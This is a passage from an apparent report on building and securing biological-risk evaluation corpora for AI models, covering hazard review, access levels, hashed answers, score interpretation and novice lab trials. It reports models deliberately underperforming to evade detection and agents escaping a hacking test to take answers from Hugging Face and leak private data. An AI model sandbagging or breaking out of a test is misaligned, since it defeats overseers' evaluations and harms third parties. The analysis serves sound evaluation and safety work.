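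The pattern of a model's mistakes can suggest that it is deliberately underperforming. It may miss easy questions that weaker models in its family get right, or do much worse on hazardous topics than on harmless ones of equal difficulty. A sudden jump in the score after brief training on a few harmless examples is another warning sign, since so little training is unlikely to teach much biology. Unlearning and hidden refusals can produce similar patterns, so testers also need to know how the developer trained the model.

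## Keeping the corpus from causing harm or leaking

A well-checked corpus is more useful to an attacker than a poorly checked one, because experts have corrected the answers and removed whatever a search engine can find. The remaining facts are reliable and hard to get elsewhere. Builders have to decide who may see which parts of the corpus, preferably before writing begins.

### Hazards in items, in their order and in the results

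A question can give away a fact in its wording, as the one about the brewery's second yeast did, and its answer or rubric usually gives away more. But a corpus can be hazardous even if every item in it is harmless. Suppose the corpus on copying the secret beer includes these questions:

- How can you tell from the taste whether a beer contains roasted barley?
- Which shops sell liquid yeast in small amounts?
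- How do you keep a small tank at a steady 12°C?
- How do you know when fermentation has finished?
- How do you compare two beers without knowing which is which?

Any beginner's book answers these questions, and a reader would learn nothing from seeing them scattered through a long quiz. But a hobbyist who sees them in this order, each labeled with its stage, can learn what to do first and what to ask next. A beginner may need the questions more than the answers, since a language model will answer most of them when asked.

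Ackerman and colleagues published the categories and elements of their schema but not the ordered list of 117 tasks. They judged that the categories and elements add nothing substantial to the open literature, while the task list could serve as a step-by-step "blueprint" for an attack. The experts' ratings of each task seem at least as sensitive, since an attacker could use them to skip nonessential steps.

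Good test design makes this problem worse. Liu and colleagues recommend matching tasks closely to the steps of a path to harm, but the closer the match, the more the task list resembles a plan. Builders can reduce the risk by storing the items in random order under meaningless numbers and keeping the file that links numbers to stages somewhere else. Using that file, they can still calculate a score for each stage. An expert who stole the items could probably work out much of the order, but a beginner would find that harder.

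Published results can also help attackers by showing which model will answer what. In BioTIER, a single theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the risky prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models tested answered every prompt in it. Marshall and colleagues identify this theme only as "CA-1", but they name the most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused 5.6% of the risky prompts. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model in their trial run because it had refused only about 8% of the prompts.

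Hiding the theme seems more useful than hiding the model. Anyone can find a permissive model by trying a few, and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 risky prompts. Naming models also puts pressure on their developers. Naming the theme would point attackers to a dangerous topic that nearly every model discusses, and developers can fix the gap if they are told about it privately. Ackerman and colleagues described two methods they used to get around refusals, which may help an attacker more than the name they withheld.

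### Reviewing hazards and limiting access

The first hazard review should happen when items are commissioned. Someone other than the writer and the editor reads a short outline of each planned item and can reject it. An outline is better than a draft because a rejected draft remains in emails and backups. When the full item arrives, the reviewer judges the question, the wrong options and the answer separately, since a question may be safe to keep if its rubric is shortened.

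The second review happens after the sources are merged. The reviewer now reads all the items for each stage together, in order, and considers what a beginner could do after reading them that they couldn't do before. Labels on the items make the review's outcome easier to apply. Marshall and colleagues label each prompt with its risk level, the skill it implies, and whether it concerns a pathogen or toxin on official control lists, so that a custodian can share one part of the set without the rest.

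The reviewers then assign access levels. For the brewery, these might be:

| Level | Contents | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Scoring code, harmless items, total scores | Anyone |
| Registered | Items about similar beers, without answers | Named testers who have signed terms of use |
| Restricted | Answers, rubrics, and items about the secret beer | Graders, each for their own items only |
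| Custodian | The file linking items to stages, and the models' full answers | Two people, who must both approve any copy |

Limiting who sees the answers does little to hinder the work, because experts who check the answer key by answering the questions blind shouldn't see it anyway, and engineers can run a test knowing only item numbers and marks. A log should record who opened which item and when, and someone has to review it.

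Models' answers need as much protection as an answer key. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark has no key, but its trial run produced a file of answers with expert ratings. Sorting that file by accuracy would produce something close to a key. Ackerman and colleagues report that 124 prompts drew answers above the lower risk threshold. They use the list of those prompts to guide safety work and don't publish it.

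Running a test also spreads the items, because every run sends the prompt to another company's servers unless the testers host the model themselves. Marshall and colleagues ran their 542 prompts ten times each on models from ten developers, and used models from three companies as judges. Testers should agree with each company beforehand on how long it may keep the prompts, and that it won't train on them.

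Legal checks belong at the start too. Lawyers checked WMDP against US export controls, which can treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A builder may therefore break the law by showing such information to a foreign reviewer, even without publishing anything. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that meets the standard for classification. A merged corpus may therefore need its own legal review even if every source passed one.

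### Real pathogens or stand-ins

Many builders leave out the pathogens that governments regulate or that armies once developed as weapons, and write about milder organisms instead. Meta's protocol questions, for example, use 15 low-risk organisms. The best argument for such stand-ins is that much laboratory skill is general. Someone who can find out why one bacterium won't grow can probably do the same for its relatives. A leak of stand-in questions also does far less damage, so more experts can check them. If an answer is disputed, an ordinary laboratory can settle it by running the experiment. Models are also less likely to refuse these questions, which makes the score a cleaner measure of capability.

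Ackerman and colleagues reply that a model may have learned different things about the dangerous organisms than about their stand-ins. Researchers publish less about routine laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with a common laboratory species, but historians have written a great deal about the pathogen's use as a weapon. A model could therefore be worse at growing the pathogen, and better at planning its use, than its scores on the stand-ins suggest. No single correction would then fix the scores, because the error would differ from stage to stage. Wang and colleagues likewise chose "genuinely hazardous" design tasks for DRYLAB-Bench, to measure the ability to carry out real threats.

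Testing with stand-ins could also overstate the danger. Developers may use the names of dangerous organisms to choose what to filter from training data or train a model to forget. A model trained this way could do well on the stand-ins but badly on the real pathogens.

Ackerman and colleagues name real pathogens in their questions but try to limit the hazard by supplying no answers. This helps less than it seems, because models can answer the questions. Experts in the trial rated 88% of the model's answers at least 6 out of 10 for accuracy, or at least "mostly accurate" on their scale. Only 42% scored 6 or more for completeness, so an attacker with the questions and a permissive model still wouldn't have a full guide.

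The builders also offer a version that replaces every bacterium's name with "[Bacteria X]", and another that removes locations too. The blanks hide which bacterium the builders paired with each question, but anyone can fill them in. Their main advantage is letting testers choose the organism. Testers who do so should repeat the search filter, because the builders applied it to each question with one bacterium, and the answer for another may be easy to find.

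The blanks also make it possible to test the disagreement directly. A tester could fill the same questions with real pathogens and with stand-ins, run both versions on several models without safeguards, and have experts grade the answers. Suppose a model gets 15% of the pairs right only for the stand-in and 10% right only for the real pathogen. Stand-ins then overstate its ability by 5 points. With 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error is:

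Margin = 1.96 × √((0.15 + 0.10 − 0.05²) / 200) ≈ 6.9 points

So 200 pairs would be too few to distinguish this gap from chance, while 800 would reduce the margin of error to about 3.4 points. If the gaps are small at every stage and for every model, builders should use stand-ins, which are safer. Gaps that change direction between stages would support Ackerman and colleagues.

They may already have some of the evidence. Their trial included one run with the original bacteria and another that randomly assigned three of the most dangerous bacteria to the same prompts. The paper doesn't report scores by bacterium, and an average difference would not show how individual questions differed. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, builders could use stand-ins for most questions and keep a small restricted set about real pathogens as a check, much as WMDP's makers did with the sensitive questions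 they held back.

### Choosing what to release

| Release | What outsiders can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Run the test and check every item | Nobody can take it back, and models may train on it |
| A public sample | See what the items look like | The sample may not resemble the rest |
| Sanitised records | Check the design, scoring and statistics | Nobody can judge the missing details |
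| Questions with hashed answers | Score a model without seeing the key | The questions are public, and short answers are easy to guess |

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests how well models resist attempts to get around their safeguards, recommends publishing overall results but giving detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. It argues that releasing exact prompts and reusable templates can make misuse easier and makes it harder to show that a model hasn't trained on the test.

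The public sample of *BioSecBench-Refusal* consists of one routine task and one with a concealed hazard. Two examples explain the format well but say almost nothing about the quality of the 105 restricted ones. If outsiders check n randomly chosen items and find no fault, the highest fault rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

Highest plausible fault rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

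This is 78% for two items and about 10% for 30. The two public evaluations also weren't a random sample, since the paper uses them as its illustrations.

*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) describes a more detailed arrangement. The benchmark uses 480 prompts based on 24 scenarios to measure how much restricted biomedical detail models disclose when a request is disguised. The public release is to include the scoring rules, the code, and the scenarios with placeholders in place of sensitive details. People who want the full prompts must state their purpose, institution and plan for protecting the data, and agree not to pass the material on. They may receive only the part they need.

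A similar rule applies to the models' answers. Refusals and general discussion can be published after routine screening, answers with technical details may need cuts, and complete procedures stay private. By the reported rates, about 64% of the 2,400 answers are refusals or general discussion and about 2% are complete procedures, so most can be published. They still need screening because a program rated them, and in a human check of 250 answers, the program missed about one in eleven of those that contained technical details.

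Zhu and colleagues will also release the human and automated labels separately from the text, so outsiders can redo the statistics but can't tell whether a scenario makes biological sense. They also report which kinds of disguise and which topics work best against each named model. This helps developers, but Marshall and colleagues hid this sort of information by calling a theme "CA-1".

Builders can add a canary string, a unique marker such as a long random code, to every file they release. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a finished model can complete the string, it was probably trained on one of those files or on a page that quotes the string. Canary strings don't stop people from reading the files, and they work only if developers look for them. They are also lost when someone rewrites a question or copies it without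 the string. Giving each approved user a different string makes leaks easier to trace.

### How hashed answers work and fail

Hashmarking lets builders publish questions with hashes of the answers instead of the answers themselves, much as websites store passwords. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly run the calculation backwards.

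Each expert writes questions and hashes the answers. The other experts answer the same questions and hash their answers too. An auditor keeps the questions on which enough experts produced the same hash, without seeing any answer in plain text, and publishes each question with its hash. A developer then hashes the model's answer and looks for a match. Everyone hashes the question and answer together, so an attacker can't reuse one table of hashed guesses across questions.

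Two answers' hashes match only if their text is identical. "CO2" and "carbon dioxide" give completely different hashes, so the method suits only questions with one exact, standard answer and can't be used to grade an explanation or a plan.

Short answers are also easy to guess. An attacker hashes every possible answer and looks for a match, which takes:

Time = possible answers × time per hash / number of processor cores

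Builders can hash the answers with a slow function that takes, say, a minute per guess on one core. An attacker can still find the answer to a four-option question in at most four minutes. A question with ten true-or-false statements has 1,024 possible answers, so it takes up to 17 hours. If the answer is one of 10,000 known chemical names, trying them all takes about a week on one core, or under two hours on a hundred. An attacker can shorten the search by asking a language model for the most likely answers and trying those first.

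The hashes could even make a mediocre model more useful to an attacker. A model that produces the right answer once in a hundred tries isn't much help to someone who can't recognise it, but a matching hash would identify it. Hashing therefore works best when the answers are obscure and too numerous to list, and the questions are safe to publish, which dangerous questions often aren't.

### The July 2026 incident

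In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking tasks, when the models escaped from the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had obtained solutions to the test from the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), covers much of what matters for storing answers. Most of the agents in the break-in already had the correct answers, which were easy to work out from the test's public code. They continued because they expected the grader to check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. Agents also copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, so the incident involved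 both cheating and a leak.

Builders should therefore keep answers off any system that a tested model could reach, and shouldn't assume an isolated environment will stay isolated. A separate grading system can collect the finished work and compare it with the answers. Copies at partners and hosting services need the same protection, since a model or a thief will get in wherever security is weakest. Encryption helps if the decryption key is stored elsewhere. When the scoring code is public, the expected answers should depend on a secret value that changes with every run. If private items leak, builders should treat them as public and either replace them or score them separately.

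The incident also gives builders a security reason to remove impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI names the lack of a safe way to give up as one of the causes. Builders should confirm that every task has a solution and let models report that they are stuck.

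Keeping records didn't prevent the incident. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how serious this was. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in. Whoever reads the logs therefore needs the authority to stop a test. CSIS reports that other frontier models have since escaped from controlled cyber tests.

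Written questions for a model without tools don't carry this risk, because the model can only produce text. This is one advantage of the simpler formats, especially for biology questions whose answers would be dangerous if leaked.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Outsiders found the shortcuts in WMDP and many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. A private test with the same faults might influence release decisions for years. Secrecy also makes it easier for a developer to choose tests on which its model looks safe, since outsiders can't see what other tests would have shown.

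OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, took the incident as proof that no company can solve AI safety by working in secret. That is a good argument for sharing methods and findings, but a weaker one for publishing hazardous items, because attackers would get them too. CSIS asks developers to disclose enough about their methods and limitations for an audit, without publishing anything that would enable misuse.

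This kind of audit can be small. An independent expert could sign the terms of use, draw 60 items at random, and check the questions, answers and grading. If all 60 are sound, the fault rate in the whole set is probably below 5%. The expert can publish that figure without revealing any items. The builder shouldn't choose the sample and ideally shouldn't be able to veto the report.

Voluntary promises of access may not be enough. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cites cybersecurity research finding that voluntary disclosures are often incomplete and that formal reporting rules can make them more specific and useful. For example, a developer that bases a release decision on a private corpus could be required to name its auditor and publish the audit's results.

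When builders are unsure, they should start with restricted access, because they can't recall a corpus once it is public. They should also set a date for reviewing that decision, or the restrictions will probably stay in place out of habit. Some items will become less hazardous as the information in them spreads, and others too easy to be useful. Builders can publish retired items that pass a new hazard review, so outsiders can check real questions without spoiling the current test.

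## What a score on the corpus says about real danger

A low score on a sound corpus is stronger evidence that a model can't help someone do harm than a high score is that it can. Anyone who wants to copy the secret beer has to know what cold does to yeast. A model that gets questions about this wrong probably can't guide a hobbyist through the whole process. If it gets them right, the hobbyist may still buy the wrong malt or spoil the batch through poor handling.

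Suppose the brewery's testers start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a new model could get a hobbyist to a convincing copy. A model with that ability would pass the question set 95% of the time, and a model without it 60% of the time. Bayes' rule gives:

P(able | pass) = 0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%

P(able | fail) = 0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 1.4%

Failing the test cuts the probability that a model has the ability to about a seventh of what it was, while passing raises it only by half. If models without the ability also start passing 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability unchanged at 10%. The test is then close to saturation, meaning that leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

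### When a low score is no comfort

A low score is reassuring only if the questions cover things the user needs from the model. For example, a rival's head brewer already knows about cold yeast, so a model that fails questions about it could still supply whatever the rival lacks.

The model also has to answer as well as it can for its score to reflect its ability. OpenAI has a private set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the expert consensus of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score was 90%. The model's real ability lies between those two scores, so it could be above or below the expert consensus. OpenAI also found that, in tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected.

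Some low scores are hard to explain. On a protein test that OpenAI is now retiring, Astra scored 0% and its predecessor scored 7.6%. The drop seems more likely to come from a flaw in the test or a change in the model's approach than from a loss of knowledge.

Attackers can also try more than once. On one of Reflection AI's tool-using biology tasks, Beam averaged 28% per attempt, but 52% when only the best of three attempts counted. The second figure matters more for users who can recognise a good attempt, and beginners often can't. OpenAI treats all its results as lower bounds, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability. Anyone can try these methods on a downloadable model after its release.

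### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a June 2025 paper by Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI, reviewed what eight developers had published about biological risk. Anthropic had just switched on stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people who have basic technical training. Ho and Berg wanted to know whether the tests supported that decision.

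Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common public sets were the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), parts of LAB-Bench, and WMDP. In early 2023, models mostly scored below expert level on the public sets. By the time of the review, they scored clearly above expert level on most of them, and the VCT was the only one of the three common sets that was not largely saturated.

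Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench. WMDP's questions reminded them of a science quiz, perhaps because its makers wanted to help models unlearn hazardous knowledge rather than to measure laboratory skill. LAB-Bench covers general biology, and its protocol questions contain planted errors, but a real attacker could look up the correct published protocol. The VCT asks about practical virology problems whose answers are hard to look up. Even so, they remained sceptical of inferring from multiple-choice results that a model would give an attacker real help.

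Most of the other evaluations were too poorly described to judge. In one Anthropic trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant extra risk was five times that, or 125%. This makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic hadn't stated the range. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing on whether they tested for biological risk.

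They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in adding safeguards. These conclusions are compatible because the models had passed most of the tests on which failure might have shown they were not dangerous, and the harm in question is extreme. But this reasoning puts the burden on developers that test and publish. A developer that runs no tests has no worrying result to explain, though its model may be just as capable.

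### What developers still report in late 2026

The table gives results from three developers' reports between September and November 2026.

| Test | Model | Score | Comparison | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | GPT-6 Astra | 56%, or 63% if refusals count as correct | 31%, estimated 80th percentile of experts | Kept |
| VCT | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | 22%, expert average | Kept |
| VCT, revised, text only | Beam | 52% | 21%, experts | Kept |
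| Short-answer ProtocolQA | GPT-6 Astra | 41%, or 45% | 54%, 80th percentile of experts | Kept |
| Tacit knowledge | GPT-6 Astra | 63%, or 90% | 80%, expert consensus | May be retired |
| TroubleshootingBench | GPT-6 Astra | 48%, or 63% | 36%, 80th percentile of experts | May be retired |
| Long virology tasks | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 81% and 87% | 80%, Anthropic's benchmark | Kept |
| DNA screening test | Claude Mythos 5.1 | All criteria met for 1 of 10 targets | All 10 targets | To be dropped |
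| World-Class Biology | Beam | 38% | 14%, biologists with PhDs | Kept |

Of the three sets that were most common in 2025, only the VCT appears in all three developers' biology results. The best models still get many of its questions wrong, so it isn't saturated in the usual sense, but it barely separates them now. Anthropic reports 55% for Opus 5, 58% for Mythos 5.1 and 59% for Mythos 5. With 322 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 5 points. When Anthropic used an older version of its test software, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, which reverses their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

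Expert-level thresholds no longer separate models either. On the test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, all thirteen open models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48% and 61%, above the expert reference. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be nearly saturated, though Astra gets many of its questions wrong. A test can stop being useful at scores well below 100% if the questions models still get wrong have doubtful answer keys, or if every new model clears the threshold.

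Anthropic has a different reason for dropping the DNA test. It doubts that the grading shows whether a design would work in a laboratory, since the grader may reject some valid designs and accept others that would fail. Low scores on such a test therefore aren't reassuring, and high scores would be only weak evidence of danger.

Reporting has widened since Epoch AI's review. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's first threshold for such weapons. That judgment is now a year old, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has an October 2026 entry for a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon.

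Developers are also asking a harder question than they did in 2025. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with basic training, so its assessment now focuses on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up experts. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of that level but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

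OpenAI has four tests for its equivalent level, three of them new and based on unpublished experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. It scored 0.53 on the older test, where the threshold is 0.60, and its best result on one of the new tests was 0.45, where the threshold is 0.75. All four thresholds are preliminary and rest at least partly on expert judgement, so the narrower miss in particular shouldn't be very reassuring.

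### What happened when novices used models in a laboratory

The best check on question scores is to give people a model and see what they can do with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the largest published trial of this kind as of February 2026. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one, with 77 people, could use AI models. Those 77 had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects.

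Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks ranged from using a pipette to growing cells and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to ask for. Nobody was allowed to help them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This doesn't show that models are useless, because so few people succeeded in either group. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a one-sided test would need this many people per group:

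n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 250

That is more than three times the size of the actual groups. The AI group's results were somewhat better on individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

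A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The interval is consistent with no benefit or a doubling, but makes a tripling unlikely.

The effect was much larger on written tests, where Zhang and colleagues found a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy. The interval for that gain starts at 2.63, just above the top of the laboratory interval. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks were different. The success rate without AI also limits how large the ratio can be. If 55% of people can grow cells without AI, no model could raise that by a factor of more than 1.8. Still, a reader who took the fourfold gain as a forecast for laboratory work would probably have expected too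 much.

The chat logs help explain the gap. Models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA assembly task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but didn't ask for the right ones more often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A corpus builder could ask "Which items on this stock list do you need?", which is easy to write and grade and tests a step where participants got stuck.

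Newer models may do better, and more laboratory evidence should follow. Reflection AI is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models. OpenAI also relies on earlier laboratory studies and acknowledges that new studies might change its decision to treat Astra as highly capable in biology.

### Trials of written plans

Planning trials are cheaper than laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Those written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and contained fewer critical failures.

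*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also reports ratios for a separate measure, scores on laboratory protocols written by experts. The ratios are 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just under Anthropic's threshold of 2. The trials were small and the ratios have no confidence intervals, so nobody can tell whether Opus 4.5 was more helpful than Opus 4, or whether it belongs above or below the threshold.

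Reflection AI ran a smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a past pandemic virus. Ten used only Beam, and ten used only Kimi K3, another open model. An expert graded the plans with a rubric.

The average scores were 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample was tiny, the difference wasn't statistically significant, the trial covered one pathogen, and nobody checked whether the plans would work in a laboratory.

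Reflection AI nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material help, which the trial doesn't establish. There was no internet-only group, so the trial couldn't measure how much either model added. Only one of the ten Beam users succeeded, but the true success rate could be as high as 45%. Beam's users may also have done worse than Kimi K3's because Beam refuses far more risky requests (65% against at most 36% on BioTIER), rather than because it is less capable.

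The trial illustrates how little a high question score guarantees. Both models scored about 60% on the human-pathogen questions, but most of their users produced plans worth nothing under the rubric. Anthropic's expert testers noticed one likely reason in Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, and those who didn't carried them forward. An error that would lose only one mark on a question set can ruin everything that follows it in a long plan.

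### The dispute over hands-on skill

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that information is only an early part of the path to an attack, since a person who has it still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Two of the trials they reviewed had an internet-only group and reported the statistics. In those trials, which had 45 and 100 participants, models gave no significant advantage over the internet alone. The authors want researchers to study all the steps to an attack, not just what models know about biology.

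Those trials used models that are now very old, and Anthropic's later planning trials gave a different result. But the point about the chain doesn't depend on the model's age, because a written question can't test whether someone has steady hands, and a trial in a fully equipped laboratory can't show whether an attacker could get access to one.

Ho and Berg accept both points but think sceptics may overstate them. Some tacit knowledge is judgement rather than manual skill, such as recognising why cells have died, and good questions can test it. Virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other barriers, and many people already have laboratory access. Anthropic provides limited evidence from a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory work. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI, so hands-on skill may be less of a barrier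 than many suppose.

The larger trial supports the sceptics more than that pilot did. About 94% of participants failed to complete the central tasks, despite having a laboratory, materials and 156 hours. But five people succeeded with only the internet for guidance, so the barrier is high rather than absolute. A determined person might keep trying for much longer than the trial's eight weeks.

The practical objection to trials is that they are slow. The participants used models from summer 2025, the results appeared in February 2026, and developers have since released several more generations. Builders can run a question set on a new model in a day. Ho and Berg suggest that developers could run laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months. Question sets could then cover the models released in between. Developers would also need to run the question sets on the models used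 in the trials, to learn what laboratory results a given score corresponds to.

### How scores become thresholds

OpenAI sets most of its thresholds for helping novices at the 80th percentile of experts' scores. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, counting refusals as correct, so as a precaution OpenAI treats it as highly capable. Anthropic calls a VCT score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22%, while OpenAI's threshold for the same test is 31%. Both thresholds are convenient reference points, but neither is based on evidence about how much harm a model with that score would enable.

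Anthropic's policy used to specify in advance which results would mean a model had crossed a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the policy now calls for a compelling argument instead. This lets Anthropic weigh all the evidence, including trials and expert opinion, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a worrying result has had any effect.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes to start from the attacker's chance of completing every stage:

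P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at the earlier ones. If a stage has alternative routes, succeeding at any one of them is enough. For example, a home brewer with two independent yeast suppliers, each with a 30% chance of selling, has a 51% chance of getting yeast (1 − 0.7²).

Existing question sets mostly cover planning and some of the technical work, and the later stages have no widely accepted tests. The paper therefore treats expert-level VCT scores as necessary but not sufficient for crossing a threshold. It would also require evidence that a model helps at the physical and hands-on stages, where, in its view, attackers are most likely to fail.

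The formula supports this only in part. Suppose a hobbyist has a 20% chance of identifying the beer's ingredients and a 2% chance of fermenting it properly, which gives a 0.4% chance of doing both. A model that raises the first figure to 80% raises the overall chance to 1.6%. The hobbyist still fails more than 98% of the time, but the risk to the brewery has quadrupled without any help from the model at the hardest stage. Help with easier stages stops mattering only when people already complete them nearly every time. If the harm is very severe, a fourfold increase in a small probability may justify safeguards.

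A developer should treat an expert-level score as a reason to add safeguards and pay for human trials, rather than as a final judgment on whether the model is dangerous. If the model scores below that level, the developer can stop testing that skill for now, provided they have reasonably ruled out refusals and deliberate underperformance.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the developer got it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. OpenAI's o3 report fully or partly met 8 of the 22 criteria that applied to its long biological-risk questions. The most criteria met for any one evaluation was 11 of 23 in the report on Anthropic's Opus 4 and 5 of 19 in the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

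Some omissions protect sensitive information, but Ho and Berg point out that many don't. The range of possible scores wouldn't help an attacker, and neither would a description of how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. A developer could disclose most of what readers need in one paragraph. For the secret beer, it might read:

We ran version 3 of the beer set (60 short-answer questions, five stages) on a model without refusal training. It had web search and three attempts per question. It averaged 74% and refused 2% of the time, and we counted refusals as wrong. Its stage scores ranged from 91% on ingredients to 48% on fermentation. Twenty home brewers with a search engine and one hour scored 41%. In March we set the threshold for adding safeguards at 60%, the score of the best home brewer. The model exceeded it, so we have added safeguards. We did not test whether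 a hobbyist can follow the model's advice in a cellar.

An hour may be too short for the home brewers, and one person's score is a shaky basis for a threshold. The 48% on fermentation, the hardest stage, may matter more than the 74% total. Readers can raise these objections only because the report gives more than the total.

Developers should also state what result would have led to a different decision. If a low score would have cleared the model but a high one would have prompted a search for flaws in the test, the test was unlikely to change the decision. Ho and Berg note that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra safety work, and suggest that outside testers may deserve more trust. But outsiders often don't get the newest models before release, and some of their published results don't name the models they tested.
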